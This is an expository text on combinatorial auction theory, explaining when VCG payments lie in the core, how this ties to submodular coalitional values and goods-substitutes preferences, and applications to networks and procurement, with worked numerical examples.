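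The buyers-are-substitutes condition now holds. Removing any group that includes D lowers the total value by at least 8, which is the sum of its members' marginal contributions. Removing any group without D leaves the total value unchanged, and its members' marginal contributions are zero. The VCG payments are also in the core, because the seller receives 12 and no coalition without D can create more than that. But w is still not submodular. Adding D does not change the value of groups without D, so B still adds 0 to A alone and 2 to A and C together.

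The buyers-are-substitutes condition also holds whenever one bidder wins every item, regardless of how the losers' values relate to one another. The losers' marginal contributions are zero, and removing a group that includes the winner lowers the coalitional value by at least as much as removing the winner alone.

The buyers-are-substitutes condition may no longer hold if the winner stays away. Without D, the auction is the (6, 6) case, where VCG payments are not in the core. An auctioneer who knows exactly who will bid needs only this condition for VCG payments to be in the core. Ausubel and Milgrom proved that VCG payments are in the core for every possible set of participants if and only if w is submodular, so an auctioneer needs submodularity if any of the potential bidders might stay away.

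## Why submodularity makes minimal core payments equal VCG payments

Minimal core payments equal VCG payments exactly when the VCG outcome is in the core. The proof uses an upper bound on what each bidder can get in the core, and it is easier to follow with payoffs than with payments. For a fixed efficient allocation, each bidder's payoff determines its payment, and the seller's revenue is w(N) minus the bidders' total payoff. The core outcomes with the lowest revenue are therefore those with the highest total bidder payoff.

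### The most a bidder can get in the core

Bidder i's VCG payoff is its marginal contribution, mᵢ = w(N) − w(N∖i). No core outcome gives i more than mᵢ. If one did, the seller and the other bidders would together get less than w(N) − mᵢ = w(N∖i), which they can create without i, so they would block the outcome.

Ausubel and Milgrom also show that some core outcome gives i exactly mᵢ. Suppose i gets mᵢ, every other bidder gets zero, and the seller gets the rest, w(N∖i). Any coalition that includes the seller and i receives w(N) in total, and no coalition can create more. A coalition that includes the seller but not i receives w(N∖i), the most it can create without i. A coalition without the seller creates nothing. So no coalition blocks this outcome.

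In the (6, 6) case, B's marginal contribution is 2. B gets 2 in the core if it pays 4 and C pays its full value of 6, which gives the seller 10. Likewise, C gets 2 if it pays 4 and B pays 6. The VCG outcome gives both of them 2, but it is not in the core because the seller and A block it.

Neither half of the proof uses submodularity, so this limit on payoffs applies in every combinatorial auction.

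### When the two rules agree

In any core outcome, the seller's revenue is w(N) minus the bidders' payoffs. Each payoff is at most mᵢ, so

core revenue ≥ w(N) − the sum of mᵢ over all bidders = VCG revenue.

The two sides are equal only if every bidder gets exactly mᵢ, which means that the outcome is the VCG outcome.

If the VCG outcome is in the core, every other core outcome has strictly higher revenue, so the VCG payments are the only minimal core payments. The VCG outcome also gives every bidder their highest payoff in the core. Ausubel and Milgrom call such a point bidder-dominant.

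If the VCG outcome is not in the core, every core outcome earns the seller strictly more than VCG does. The bidders also disagree about which core outcome is best. Each bidder can get its mᵢ in some core outcome, so an outcome that was best for all of them would have to give every bidder its mᵢ, and only the VCG outcome does that. Instead there are several bidder-optimal core points, where no bidder can gain within the core unless another loses. With (6, 6), these are all the outcomes in which B and C split a total payoff of 2. If B pays 4 and C pays 6, C can pay less only if B pays more.

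Replacing VCG payments with minimal core payments therefore changes nothing when the VCG outcome is already in the core. Day and Milgrom list this among the advantages of core-selecting auctions that minimise revenue.

### The condition for one fixed set of bidders

It remains to find out when a coalition can block the VCG outcome. Take a group T of bidders and consider the coalition of the seller and everyone outside T. Under VCG, the members of T keep the sum of their marginal contributions, and the coalition has the rest of w(N). By trading alone it could create w(N∖T). It therefore has no reason to object if

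w(N) − the sum of mᵢ over T ≥ w(N∖T).

Moving the terms around gives

w(N) − w(N∖T) ≥ the sum of mᵢ over T,

which is the buyers-are-substitutes inequality for T. Every coalition that includes the seller consists of the seller and the bidders outside some group T, so there is one such inequality for each possible blocking coalition. This proves the following equivalence:

*For one fixed set of bidders N, minimal core payments equal VCG payments if and only if the buyers-are-substitutes condition holds.*

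Bikhchandani and Ostroy (2002) established the result in *The Package Assignment Model*. They treat the sale of packages as a linear programming problem and ask when prices, possibly with a separate price for each package, can produce the VCG payoffs. Ausubel had a version of the condition earlier. In a footnote to their 2001 draft, Ausubel and Milgrom trace both submodularity of w and a weaker necessary condition to a 1997 paper by Ausubel.

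When the inequality fails for some T, the blocking coalition could gain the amount by which the inequality fails. With (6, 6), the inequality for B and C fails by 2, so the seller and A could gain 2 by trading alone.

Checking this condition takes less work than checking submodularity. The inequality holds automatically when T is a single bidder, so only groups of two or more need checking. Ten bidders form 1,013 such groups, compared with the 11,520 pair inequalities that define submodularity. But the result of the check applies only if exactly those ten bidders take part.

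### The condition for every possible set of participants

Suppose instead that some of the bidders in N may stay away. The condition is then stronger:

*Minimal core payments equal VCG payments for every possible set of participants if and only if w is submodular.*

Ausubel and Milgrom published this theorem in 2002. To prove that submodularity is enough, let R be the set of participating bidders. Each bidder i in R has a VCG payoff of w(R) − w(R∖i). We then check whether the seller and any group S within R can block the VCG outcome.

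1. Start with S and add the missing participants one at a time, in any order, until the group is R. The amounts they add to the coalitional value sum to w(R) − w(S).
2. When bidder i joins, everyone already in the group belongs to R∖i. By submodularity, i adds at least as much to this group as it would add to R∖i. The amount it would add to R∖i is its VCG payoff.
3. The VCG payoffs of the missing participants therefore sum to at most w(R) − w(S).
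4. The seller and S have the rest of w(R), which is at least w(S). They cannot do better alone, so they do not block.

With (4, 3), for example, the seller and C could create a value of 3 by themselves. Adding B raises the value by 4, and then adding A raises it by 3, to 10. Together B and A add 7, but their VCG payoffs are only 0 and 3. That leaves 7 for the seller and C, more than the 3 they could create alone.

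With (6, 6), the same steps fail for the coalition of the seller and A, which has value 10. B adds nothing when it joins, and C then adds 2. Step 2 is false because B's VCG payoff is 2, which is more than B added. Together B and C receive 4 but raise the value by only 2, so the seller and A get 2 less than the 10 they could have earned on their own.

For the converse, suppose w is not submodular. Then the pair inequality fails for some group S and some bidders i and j outside it:

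w(S ∪ i) + w(S ∪ j) < w(S ∪ i ∪ j) + w(S).

Let S, i and j be the only participants, and write R for this set. Bidder i's VCG payoff is w(R) − w(S ∪ j), and bidder j's is w(R) − w(S ∪ i). Subtracting both from w(R) leaves the seller and S with

w(S ∪ i) + w(S ∪ j) − w(R),

which is less than w(S) because the pair inequality fails. The seller and S are a blocking coalition. Milgrom puts the reason informally: i and j together get more than they jointly add to S.

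The example by Mishra and Parkes in the previous section shows how this happens when no bidder insists on getting both items. The total value of 9 would be 6 without buyer 1 and 5 without buyer 2, so their VCG payoffs are 3 and 4. Buyer 1 values its item at 3 and so pays nothing, while buyer 2 values its item at 6 and so pays 2. The seller receives 2 for the two items, although buyer 3 would pay up to 4 for them.

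The proof of the converse shows that a blocking coalition exists only for the auction whose sole participants are i, j and the members of S. If more bidders take part, VCG payments may be in the core again, as happened when bidder D joined the (6, 6) case and won both items.

### The shape of the core

The step-by-step argument proves more than it set out to prove. It uses only one fact about the VCG payoffs, which is that no missing participant gets more than its marginal contribution. The same steps therefore work for any division of w(R) that gives no bidder more than its marginal contribution and gives nobody less than zero. All these divisions are in the core. Since no core outcome can exceed the limits on individual bidders, there are no others. When w is submodular, the core is

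all divisions of w(R) in which each bidder i gets between 0 and its marginal contribution, and the seller gets the rest.

Maniyar shows that for a fixed set N, the buyers-are-substitutes condition is already enough to make minimal core payments equal VCG payments. If each bidder i in a group T gets at most its marginal contribution mᵢ, the group gets at most the sum of these contributions. Under the condition, this sum is at most w(N) − w(N∖T), which is the core's limit on the group's payoff. The limits on individual bidders therefore imply the limits on every group.

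When coalitional values are submodular, each winner's core payment can be anything from its VCG payment up to its full value, whatever the other winners pay. In the running example, suppose B and C each value an item at 6 as before, but A now values each item at 5 and the pair at 10. Without B, the auctioneer would give one item to C and the other to A, for a total value of 11, so B's VCG payment is 11 − 6 = 5. C's is also 5. The core consists of all payments in which B and C each pay between 5 and 6. On a graph with B's payment on one axis and C's on the other, this is a square with the VCG payments at its lower-left corner.

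In the original (6, 6) case, where A wants only the pair, the limits on individual bidders again restrict each payment to between 4 and 6, which gives a square. But the two payments must also total at least 10, which removes the half of the square containing the VCG payments and leaves a triangle with corners at (4, 6), (6, 4) and (6, 6). All the minimal core payments lie on its long edge, from (4, 6) to (6, 4).

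A offers 10 for the pair in both versions. When A also bids 5 for each single item, it competes with B and C separately, and their VCG payments of 5 each already add up to 10. When A bids only for the pair, it competes with B and C jointly, and the VCG rule does not charge them for this joint competition.

In the square, the auctioneer can reduce B's payment to its minimum without changing C's, so the total is lowest when each bidder pays their own minimum. On the long edge of the triangle, the auctioneer can lower B's payment only by raising C's, so it has to choose how to divide the total between them.

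### Why revenue can still be zero

VCG payments can be in the core and still bring in little or nothing. To see what determines the revenue, suppose that the bidders in N join one at a time in some order. What they add when they join sums to w(N). VCG revenue is w(N) minus the sum of the marginal contributions, so it equals

the sum, over all bidders, of what each one adds when it joins minus what it adds to the full set of other bidders.

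With (4, 3) and the order C, B, A, the bidders add 3, 4 and 3 as they arrive. Their marginal contributions to the full group are 0, 0 and 3, so the differences are 3, 4 and 0, which sum to the revenue of 7. When w is submodular, no difference can be negative. A difference is positive only if that bidder's contribution falls as others arrive, which happens when bidders compete for the same items.

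In Maniyar's auction of three licences, one buyer adds 10 and the other adds 8, and each contribution is the same with or without the other buyer. Every difference is therefore zero, so VCG revenue and minimal core revenue are both zero. In the core, the first buyer can pay anything from 0 to 10 and the second anything from 0 to 8, so core revenue ranges from 0 to 18.

A third buyer would not help the seller, because there would still be a licence for everyone. Only a fourth buyer would create a positive price. If the third and fourth buyers valued a licence at 5 and 4, the first three would win and pay 4 each. The seller could raise 8 from the original two buyers by offering a single licence, but the buyer who values a licence at 8 would get nothing while two licences went unsold. This outcome would be inefficient and therefore outside the core.

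The FCC's incentive auction shows how little a core requirement may add in practice. Maniyar notes that around DeKalb and Kenosha, payments equal to Dish Network's losing bid, about 2% of what the winners had bid, would have been enough to rule out a deal between the seller and Dish. Maniyar also cites Ausubel and Baranov's count of three areas in which the assignment stage raised no revenue.

### The most equal division in the core

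Minimal core payments give the core outcome that is worst for the seller. Maniyar instead looks for the most equal division in the core, counting the seller as one of the players.

Maniyar's measure of equality is Lorenz dominance. One division of a total Lorenz dominates another if, for every k, its k poorest players together get at least as much as the k poorest in the other. For example, (40, 40, 20) dominates (50, 30, 20). The smallest share is 20 either way, but the two smallest shares add up to 60 in the first division and only 50 in the second. By a theorem G. H. Hardy published in 1929, a division that dominates another is at least as good under every welfare measure that adds up an increasing, concave function of each player's payoff, so people can agree on that ranking even if they disagree about how much weight to give the poor.

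The difficulty is that two divisions may not be comparable. With (7, 1, 2) and (5, 5, 0), the poorest player is better off in the first, but the two poorest together are better off in the second. A set of divisions may therefore contain no member that dominates all the others. Maniyar proves that the core does contain one, and only one, whenever buyers are substitutes. To find it, solve

x + the sum of min(x, mᵢ) over all bidders = w(N)

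for x. The seller gets x, and each bidder gets x or its marginal contribution, whichever is smaller. For the three licences, the equation is x + min(x, 10) + min(x, 8) = 18, so x = 6 and everyone gets 6. The buyers pay 4 and 2, and the seller's revenue rises from 0 to 6.

The most equal core division need not give everyone the same amount. In another of Maniyar's examples, one buyer values item a at 60, and two others value item b at 40 and 30. The buyers' marginal contributions are 60, 10 and 0, and the seller gets 30 under VCG. The most equal core division gives 45 each to the seller and the first buyer, and 10 and 0 to the other two buyers, who cannot get more in the core.

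The proof starts from the VCG outcome and moves money from the best-off bidders to the seller until the seller has as much as they do. Moving money from a bidder to the seller never takes an outcome out of the core, because the only coalitions that lose by it include the bidder but not the seller, and such coalitions can create no value. At the end, every player has the same amount x, except for bidders who have less than x but already have as much as the core allows. No other core outcome can give the players at the bottom more, so none is more equal.

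This method always gives the seller at least an equal share of w(N) and at least as much as any bidder. If the seller's VCG revenue is already at least as large as every bidder's marginal contribution, no transfer is needed and the VCG outcome is the most equal one. This happens with (4, 3), where the seller gets 7 and A gets 3.

If buyers are not substitutes, the equation can give a division that some coalition would block. For example, with (6, 6) its solution is x = 8, which is the VCG outcome. The core has a most equal division in this case, with B and C paying 5 each and the seller getting 10. But Maniyar constructs a three-item auction whose core contains no division that dominates all the others.

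When the auctioneer does not know the bidders' values, the most equal division has the more serious problem of rewarding bidders for understating them. Suppose the auctioneer charges the corresponding payments in the three-licence auction, and the buyer who values a licence at 10 reports a value of only 4. The equation becomes x + min(x, 4) + min(x, 8) = 12, so x = 4. The buyer still wins a licence, pays 4 − 4 = 0, and keeps 10 instead of 6.

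An efficient auction that makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy and always ends in the core has to charge VCG payments, so it gives the most equal division of the surplus only where the VCG outcome is the most equal one. Maniyar shows as a corollary that it can do so for every combination of values only if VCG revenue is never smaller than the largest marginal contribution. This condition cannot hold under Maniyar's assumption that any bidder's values could be zero. If all but one bidder have zero values, the remaining bidder pays nothing under VCG and keeps the whole surplus, while the most equal division would give the seller half.

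Maniyar's alternative is a bargaining game for players who already know one another's marginal contributions. The items go to the efficient winners whatever happens, and only the payments are open. The seller proposes how to divide the surplus, keeping some amount z. The buyers then accept or reject in turn. If all accept, the proposal takes effect. The first to reject settles separately, with a payoff that depends on z, and the seller makes a new proposal to the rest. The rejecting buyer gets the larger of two amounts:

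- z, or its own marginal contribution if that is smaller;
- what would be left of the surplus if the seller took z and every other remaining buyer got z or its own marginal contribution, whichever is smaller.

With the three licences, a seller who asks for too much or too little does worse than with z = 6. If z is 9, the buyer worth 10 can reject and leave with 9. The seller and the other buyer then split the remaining 9 equally, so the seller ends with 4.5. If the seller asks for only 4, hoping a buyer will leave with little, a buyer who rejects leaves with 18 − 4 − 4 = 10, and the seller gets half of the remaining 8. Maniyar proves that when buyers are substitutes, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one where each player's choice is optimal at every stage) gives the most equal core division. An auctioneer could use the game only after learning the marginal contributions in some other way,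 but auctions are usually held to get bidders to reveal their values.

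## Which bidder valuations make the coalitional value function submodular

The coalitional value function w depends on the bidders' package values, and before the auction the auctioneer knows at most what kinds of values the bidders might have. To tell in advance whether minimal core payments will equal VCG payments, the auctioneer needs a condition it can check one bidder at a time. In an ordinary sale, that condition is goods substitutes.

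### Goods substitutes and indirect utility

Suppose each item has a price, the same for every bidder, and a package costs the sum of its items' prices. Each bidder picks the package with the largest surplus, meaning its value minus its cost. Goods are substitutes for a bidder if raising some items' prices never makes the bidder drop an item whose price has not changed. Kelso and Crawford introduced this condition in 1982 in a model of firms hiring workers. At some prices a bidder is indifferent between packages, so Ausubel and Milgrom apply the definition only at prices where one package is strictly best.

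Bidder B in the running example meets the condition. It wants one item and buys the cheaper one, so a higher price for one item never reduces its demand for the other. A bidder with additive values, who values a package at the sum of its items' values, also meets the condition because it decides on each item separately. Bidder A does not meet it. If both items cost 4, A buys the pair for a surplus of 2. If the price of the first item rises to 8, A buys nothing, dropping the second item even though its price is still 4.

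When all the items are identical, the condition requires only that each additional unit be worth no more to the bidder than the one before.

A bidder's indirect utility is the largest surplus it can get at given prices. For a price list p,

u(p) = the maximum, over all packages X, of v(X) − the cost of X at prices p.

Ausubel and Milgrom prove that goods are substitutes for a bidder if and only if u is submodular in prices. For any two price lists p and q, let h be the list with the higher of the two prices for each item, and ℓ the list with the lower. Submodularity means that

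u(p) + u(q) ≥ u(h) + u(ℓ).

A small increase in one item's price costs a bidder the amount of the increase if the bidder buys the item, and nothing otherwise. If goods are substitutes, raising another item's price first may lead the bidder to start buying this item but never to stop. The increase therefore costs the bidder at least as much when other prices are high as when they are low, which is what submodularity of u requires. If goods are not substitutes, a higher price for another item sometimes makes the bidder drop this one, and the inequality fails.

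Take the price lists (4, 8) and (8, 4), for which h is (8, 8) and ℓ is (4, 4). For a bidder who values either item at 6, the left side is 2 + 2 and the right side is 0 + 2, so the inequality holds. A gets nothing at either of the first two lists but gets 2 when both items cost 4, so the left side is 0, the right side is 2, and the inequality fails.

### Why goods substitutes make w submodular

Ausubel and Milgrom first give an informal argument. When a bidder joins a group and takes some items, the effect on the other members is like a price increase on those items. If goods are substitutes, the other members then value the remaining items more. A larger group therefore loses more value by giving up any package to a further newcomer, so the newcomer adds less.

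The relation between the two conditions was, in the words of Milgrom, "known but opaque", and Milgrom's 2011 proof is more direct. It rewrites w(S), which is a maximum over allocations, as a minimum over prices. For a price list p and a group S, let

F(p, S) = the sum of all item prices + the sum of uᵢ(p) over the bidders i in S.

F(p, S) is never less than w(S). By the definition of indirect utility, a bidder's value for any package is at most uᵢ(p) plus the package's cost. In any allocation, the total value is therefore at most the sum of the indirect utilities plus the prices of the items sold, and this is at most F(p, S). The two are equal if, at prices p, everyone in S can have a package it likes best and any unsold item costs zero. Such prices exist whenever goods are substitutes for every bidder in S, a result that goes back to Kelso and Crawford. In that case,

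w(S) = the minimum of F(p, S) over all price lists p.

Now take two groups S and T. Let p be the price list that minimises F for S, and q the one that minimises it for T. With h and ℓ defined as before, the claim is that

F(p, S) + F(q, T) ≥ F(h, S ∪ T) + F(ℓ, S ∩ T).

We can check this one term at a time:

- The item prices contribute the same amount to both sides, since for every item the higher and the lower price add up to the original two.
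- A bidder in both groups contributes u(p) + u(q) on the left and u(h) + u(ℓ) on the right. The left is at least as large because u is submodular.
- A bidder in S only contributes u(p) on the left and u(h) on the right. The left is at least as large because higher prices never help a buyer. The same holds for a bidder in T only, with q in place of p.

The left side equals w(S) + w(T). The right side is at least w(S ∪ T) + w(S ∩ T), because F never falls below w. So w is submodular. In general, if a function is submodular in two sets of variables together, minimising over one set leaves a function submodular in the other. Here we minimise over the prices, and the remaining variables record who takes part.

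Equating w(S) with a minimum over prices is valid for a single bidder whatever its valuation, because at zero prices the bidder's indirect utility is its value for all the items. The equality can fail for a group. In the (6, 6) case, w is 10 for A and B, but the lowest possible F is 11. This occurs when both items cost 5, which gives A a surplus of 0 and B a surplus of 1. Ausubel and Milgrom's proof applies the single-bidder formula to a group without stating that suitable prices must exist. The theorem is still correct because goods substitutes guarantee those prices.

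### The converse, and additive bidders as price lists

The proof of the converse uses additive bidders, whose values act as prices for another bidder. Suppose there are only two bidders, one with some valuation v and one who values each item j additively at pⱼ. Giving item j to the first bidder loses the pⱼ it would be worth to the second, so the best allocation gives the first bidder the package it would buy at prices p. The coalitional value is the sum of the prices plus u(p). If another additive bidder joins with values q, each item the first bidder does not get goes to whichever additive bidder values it more, so the first bidder in effect faces prices hⱼ = max(pⱼ, qⱼ).

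Bidder A's failure to satisfy the inequality for u can be turned into a failure of submodularity for w in this way. Let three additive bidders compete with A for the two items. R values each item at 4, P values the items at 4 and 8, and Q values them at 8 and 4. Then

- w is 10 for A and R, because A takes the pair;
- w is 12 for A, R and P, and also for A, R and Q;
- w is 16 for all four, with Q taking the first item and P the second.

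P adds 2 to the value of the group of A and R, but 4 once Q has joined, so the coalitional value function is not submodular. P and Q each win an item worth 8 to them and pay 4 under VCG. The seller collects 8 in total, although A would pay up to 10 for both items.

Milgrom's proof of the converse does the same for any valuation v that is not a substitutes valuation. The indirect utility u of v is not submodular, so some price lists p and q violate the submodularity inequality for u. If the bidder with valuation v faces three additive bidders with values ℓ, p and q, the item prices cancel, and submodularity of w would require the same inequality that u violates.

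Ausubel and Milgrom state the theorem for an auction with one unit of each item and at least four possible bidders. Each bidder's valuation can be any member of a set V, and V contains all additive valuations. The theorem says that the following are equivalent:

1. Every valuation in V is a substitutes valuation.
2. w is submodular for every combination of valuations from V.
3. VCG payments are in the core for every combination of valuations from V.

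If V contains all additive valuations and at least one valuation that is not a substitutes valuation, then there are four bidders with valuations in V whose VCG payments are outside the core. To construct them, Ausubel and Milgrom start with a bidder who has the non-substitutes valuation. They find prices at which lowering the price of one item slightly makes this bidder buy both that item and a second one, while raising it slightly makes the bidder buy neither. They then add three bidders with additive values. The first values the two items at these prices, the second values all the remaining items at their prices, and the third wants only the item whose price changed and values it at more than its price.

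### Submodular package values are not enough

This construction works even when every bidder's own values are submodular, as they were in the example with bidders E, F, G and H. Suppose an auction has three items and four bidders:

- Bidder 1 values any single item at 20, items 1 and 2 together at 40, either of the other pairs at 30, and all three items at 40.
- Bidder 2 wants only item 3, at a value of 5.
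- Bidder 3 values item 1 at 13 and item 2 at 12, and both at 25.
- Bidder 4 wants only item 1, at a value of 20.

Bidder 1's values are submodular. Items 1 and 2 are each worth 20 alone or when added to the other, and 10 when added to any package that contains item 3. Item 3 is worth 20 alone, 10 when added to item 1 or item 2, and nothing when added to both. But goods are not substitutes for bidder 1. The table gives its surplus from each package when item 2 costs 12, item 3 costs 5 and the price of item 1 varies.

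| Package | Item 1 costs 12 | Item 1 costs 13 | Item 1 costs 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Item 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Item 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Items 1 and 2 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Items 1 and 3 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Items 2 and 3 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| All three | 11 | 10 | 9 |

When the price of item 1 rises above 13, bidder 1 switches from items 1 and 2 to item 3 alone, dropping item 2 even though its price has not changed. Bidder 1 is indifferent when the three items' prices are 13, 12 and 5, which are the values of bidders 3 and 2 for those items.

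| Group of bidders | w | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 45 | Items 1 and 2 to bidder 1, item 3 to bidder 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 45 | The same |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 50 | Item 1 to bidder 4, items 2 and 3 to bidder 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 52 | Item 1 to bidder 4, item 2 to bidder 3, item 3 to bidder 1 |

Bidder 3 adds nothing to the value of the coalition of bidders 1 and 2, but adds 2 once bidder 4 joins, even though bidders 3 and 4 both value item 1. When bidder 4 takes item 1, bidder 1 no longer has a good use for item 2 and takes item 3 instead, which leaves item 2 for bidder 3.

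Under VCG, bidder 1 pays 5 for item 3, which is what the item is worth to bidder 2. Bidder 3 pays 10 for item 2, because bidder 1 would gain 10 from having it as well as item 3. Bidder 4 pays 13, so revenue is 28. Bidder 1's payoff is 15 and bidder 2's is zero, so the seller and these two bidders get 43 in total, but they could get 45 by trading among themselves. To remove that gain, bidders 3 and 4 would have to pay at least 25 between them instead of 23, and minimal core revenue is 30.

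With only two items, submodular values and goods substitutes are the same condition. A rise in the price of item 1 could break the substitutes condition only by moving the bidder from buying both items to buying neither. In that case item 2 alone must give the bidder a negative surplus, as it did before the rise. With submodular values, the surpluses from the two single items add up to at least the surplus from the pair. Item 1 alone would therefore have been better than the pair at the old prices, so the bidder would not have bought both.

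Three items can be split into a pair and a single item in three ways. Each split gives a sum, the bidder's value for the pair plus its value for the single item. A bidder with submodular values has substitutes preferences only if at least two of the three sums tie for the largest. Bidder 1's sums are 60, 50 and 50, so it does not meet this condition. A valuation chosen at random from the submodular ones will almost never have such a tie. Bikhchandani and Mishra (2026), in *Strategy-proof and Efficient Job Matching with Participation Constraints*, cite a 2006 theorem by Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan that substitutes valuations have measure zero among submodular ones.

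Bikhchandani and Mishra also show what submodular values can guarantee without the substitutes condition. In their model, firms hire workers. Each firm's value for each group of workers is public, but only the workers know their own costs of working at each firm. Under VCG salaries, workers report these costs truthfully, but firms may lose money. Suppose a firm earns 10 from two workers together and nothing from either alone, and working there costs each worker 3. VCG pays each worker 10 minus the other's cost of 3, or 7, so the firm pays 14 and loses 4.

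Three conditions on the firms' values give three levels of protection:

- VCG never makes a firm lose money, whatever the workers' costs, if and only if a group of workers is always worth at least the sum of what the firm would lose by removing each member separately.
- No firm ever gains by firing some of its workers if and only if the firms' values are submodular.
- Only the substitutes condition ensures that no group of firms and workers could do better by leaving.

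Bikhchandani and Mishra argue that the second level may be enough inside one organisation. A school district can stop one school from hiring another's teachers, but it cannot easily make a school absorb a loss. An auctioneer who could prevent side deals might likewise worry less about the core, but would still be turning down higher offers.

### How much the converse should worry an auctioneer

Ausubel and Milgrom defend the substitutes condition, which can seem too strong given the (4, 3) case, by pointing out that an auctioneer knows only the range of possible valuations. That range can also cover uncertainty about who will take part, because an absent bidder is equivalent to one whose values are all zero.

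The strength of this answer depends on two assumptions in the theorem. One is that any combination of valuations from V can occur. An auctioneer who knew that A valued the pair at exactly 10, and that neither B nor C valued an item at more than 5, would know that w was submodular. But auctioneers seldom know how one bidder's values compare with the others', and those who do have less need of an auction.

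The other assumption, that V contains every additive valuation, is easier to question. Suppose every bidder is like A and wants only the complete set of items. None of them has substitutes preferences, yet w is submodular, as in a single-item auction, because w(S) is just the highest value among the bidders in S. Submodularity breaks when bidders who need a package compete with bidders who are content with its parts. Spectrum auctions usually have this mixture, since national carriers compete with regional ones. The theorem does not apply to markets whose structure rules it out.

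The theorem also doesn't establish how often submodularity fails. If b and c were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 10, with A's value for the pair fixed at 10, w would fail to be submodular whenever b + c exceeded 10, which would happen half of the time. Failures could be much rarer if the regional bidders were usually too weak to beat the bidder who wants everything.

Ausubel and Milgrom point out that auctioneers allow package bids mainly because they expect some items to be complements, and submodularity is not guaranteed in that case. I find this persuasive for auctions open to many kinds of bidders. In those auctions, an auctioneer can rely on submodularity only if some feature of the market ensures it.

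### Matroids, networks and procurement

The simplest such structure is a limit on which bidders can win together. In *Core-competitive Auctions*, each bidder either wins or loses and has a single value for winning, and the auction's rules specify which groups can win together. The paper gives a short proof that VCG revenue equals minimal core revenue, whatever the bidders' values, if these feasible groups form a matroid. In a matroid, every subset of a feasible group is feasible, and if one feasible group is larger than another, some member of the larger group can join the smaller one and the group stays feasible.

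If k identical items are sold to bidders who want one each, any group of up to k bidders can win, so the groups that can win together form a matroid. They also form a matroid if each bidder wants any one item from its own list and values every item on that list equally.

The proof uses exchanges between winners and losers. In a matroid, if a winner drops out, the best replacement is a single loser, so the winner's VCG payment is the highest value among the losers who could take its place. Suppose a group of losers offers to replace some of the winners. The matroid property lets us match each of these losers with a different winner whose place it could take, and that winner already pays at least the loser's value. The losers therefore cannot offer more in total than the winners they would replace already pay. The argument works for any values, including zeros, so it covers every set of participants,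 and w is submodular.

The running example is not a matroid, because B and C can win together and A can win alone, but neither B nor C can win with A. *Core-competitive Auctions* studies the same structure in online advertising, where a space on a web page can show either one image or several text ads.

The function w can be submodular even if the items are complements. In *Auction-based allocation of routes in capacity-constrained networks* (October 2026), for example, bidders buy gas that travels through pipes of limited capacity. A buyer needs space on every pipe along a route, so space on one pipe may be worthless without space on the next. But w is still submodular if every gas source is open to all buyers at the same price and buyers care only about how much gas reaches them.

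The proof follows the duality argument, with a gas price at each node of the network instead of a price for each item. A buyer's surplus depends only on the price at its own node, so prices at other nodes cannot make it buy less. The remaining term is what the pipes earn. Each pipe earns its capacity times the amount by which the price difference between its ends exceeds the transport cost, or zero if the difference does not exceed that cost. This is submodular in the two prices because it is a convex function of their difference.

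The result fails if some buyers have private access to a source. Suppose one pipe runs from node 1 to node 2 and another from node 2 to node 3, each with a capacity of one unit. X wants a unit carried from node 1 to node 3, Y from node 1 to node 2, and Z from node 2 to node 3, and each bidder values this at 2. Only Z can inject gas at node 2. Y and Z win and pay nothing under VCG, although X would pay up to 2 for both pipes. If X could also buy gas at node 2, it would need only the second pipe and would compete with Z directly. Private access creates the same mixture of bidders as in the running example, where one bidder needs everything and the others each need a part.

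Limits on how much gas a buyer may take from each source can also break submodularity, even if everyone faces the same prices. In one example, X and Y must both get most of their gas through the same pipe, while Z can use a source further along. Y adds only half a unit of value when X is the only rival. When Z joins, it takes X's place on a later pipe and draws on the nearer source. This leaves the first pipe free for Y, which now adds a full unit.

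In procurement, the auctioneer buys from suppliers, and the counterpart of w is the lowest cost at which a group of suppliers can meet the buyer's needs. Karaca, Sessa and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods*, prove that VCG payments are in the core for every set of suppliers and every set of bids if and only if this cost is supermodular. Supermodularity means that adding a supplier to a group never saves the buyer more than adding the same supplier to a subset of that group. Since a group's value is the negative of its cost, this condition is equivalent to w being submodular.

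For a single good bought in equal steps, the coalitional value function is submodular if each further step costs a supplier more than the last. In an example from Karaca and colleagues that violates this condition, a buyer needs 800 megawatts of power. Supplier 1 offers 400 MW for $100, supplier 2 offers 400 MW for $400, and supplier 3 offers only the full 800 MW, for $600. Suppliers 1 and 2 win, and VCG pays them $200 and $500. The buyer spends $700, although supplier 3 offered the same amount of power for $600.

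If supplier 3 also offers 400 MW for $300, suppliers 1 and 3 win, and VCG pays supplier 1 $300 and supplier 3 $400. The buyer still spends $700, but the payments are now in the core. Supplier 3 earns a $100 profit, so it would no longer agree to supply all 800 MW for less than $700. Whether payments are in the core therefore depends on the other participants' payoffs as well as the buyer's total payment.

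With several types of good, rising marginal costs do not guarantee submodularity, because the buyer's requirements can make suppliers complements. In another example by Karaca and colleagues, a buyer needs 100 MW each of types B and C, and one supplier offers, for $500, a type A that can replace both. If one B supplier and one C supplier bid zero, VCG pays each of them $400, and the A supplier could undercut the total of $800. If instead each unit of A can replace B or C but not both, the cheapest B and C suppliers, with costs of $350 and $250, win by bidding truthfully, and VCG again pays them $400 each. No coalition can undercut this total, because replacing both suppliers would cost $800. Karaca and colleagues prove that costs are supermodular if each supplier's costs are convex and the buyer's requirement is a supermodular function of the set of types, meaning that the requirements for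 the union and the intersection of any two sets add up to at least the requirements for the two sets.

Real electricity markets usually fail this test because transmission line limits do not have the required form. Karaca and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms*, therefore measure how far a market is from meeting it. They divide the value lost by removing a group of bidders by the sum of the values lost by removing each member separately, and take the smallest such ratio over all groups. The result is 1 when the condition holds and smaller when it fails. In the (6, 6) case it is one half, because removing both B and C lowers the total value by 2, while the losses from removing each separately add up to 4. The closer the ratio is to 1, the less bidders can gain from collusion under VCG.

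### Auctions in which bidders also sell

All these results assume that bidders only buy. Rostek and Yoder show that if bidders can also sell, the goods substitutes condition is no longer sufficient or necessary for VCG payments to be in the core.

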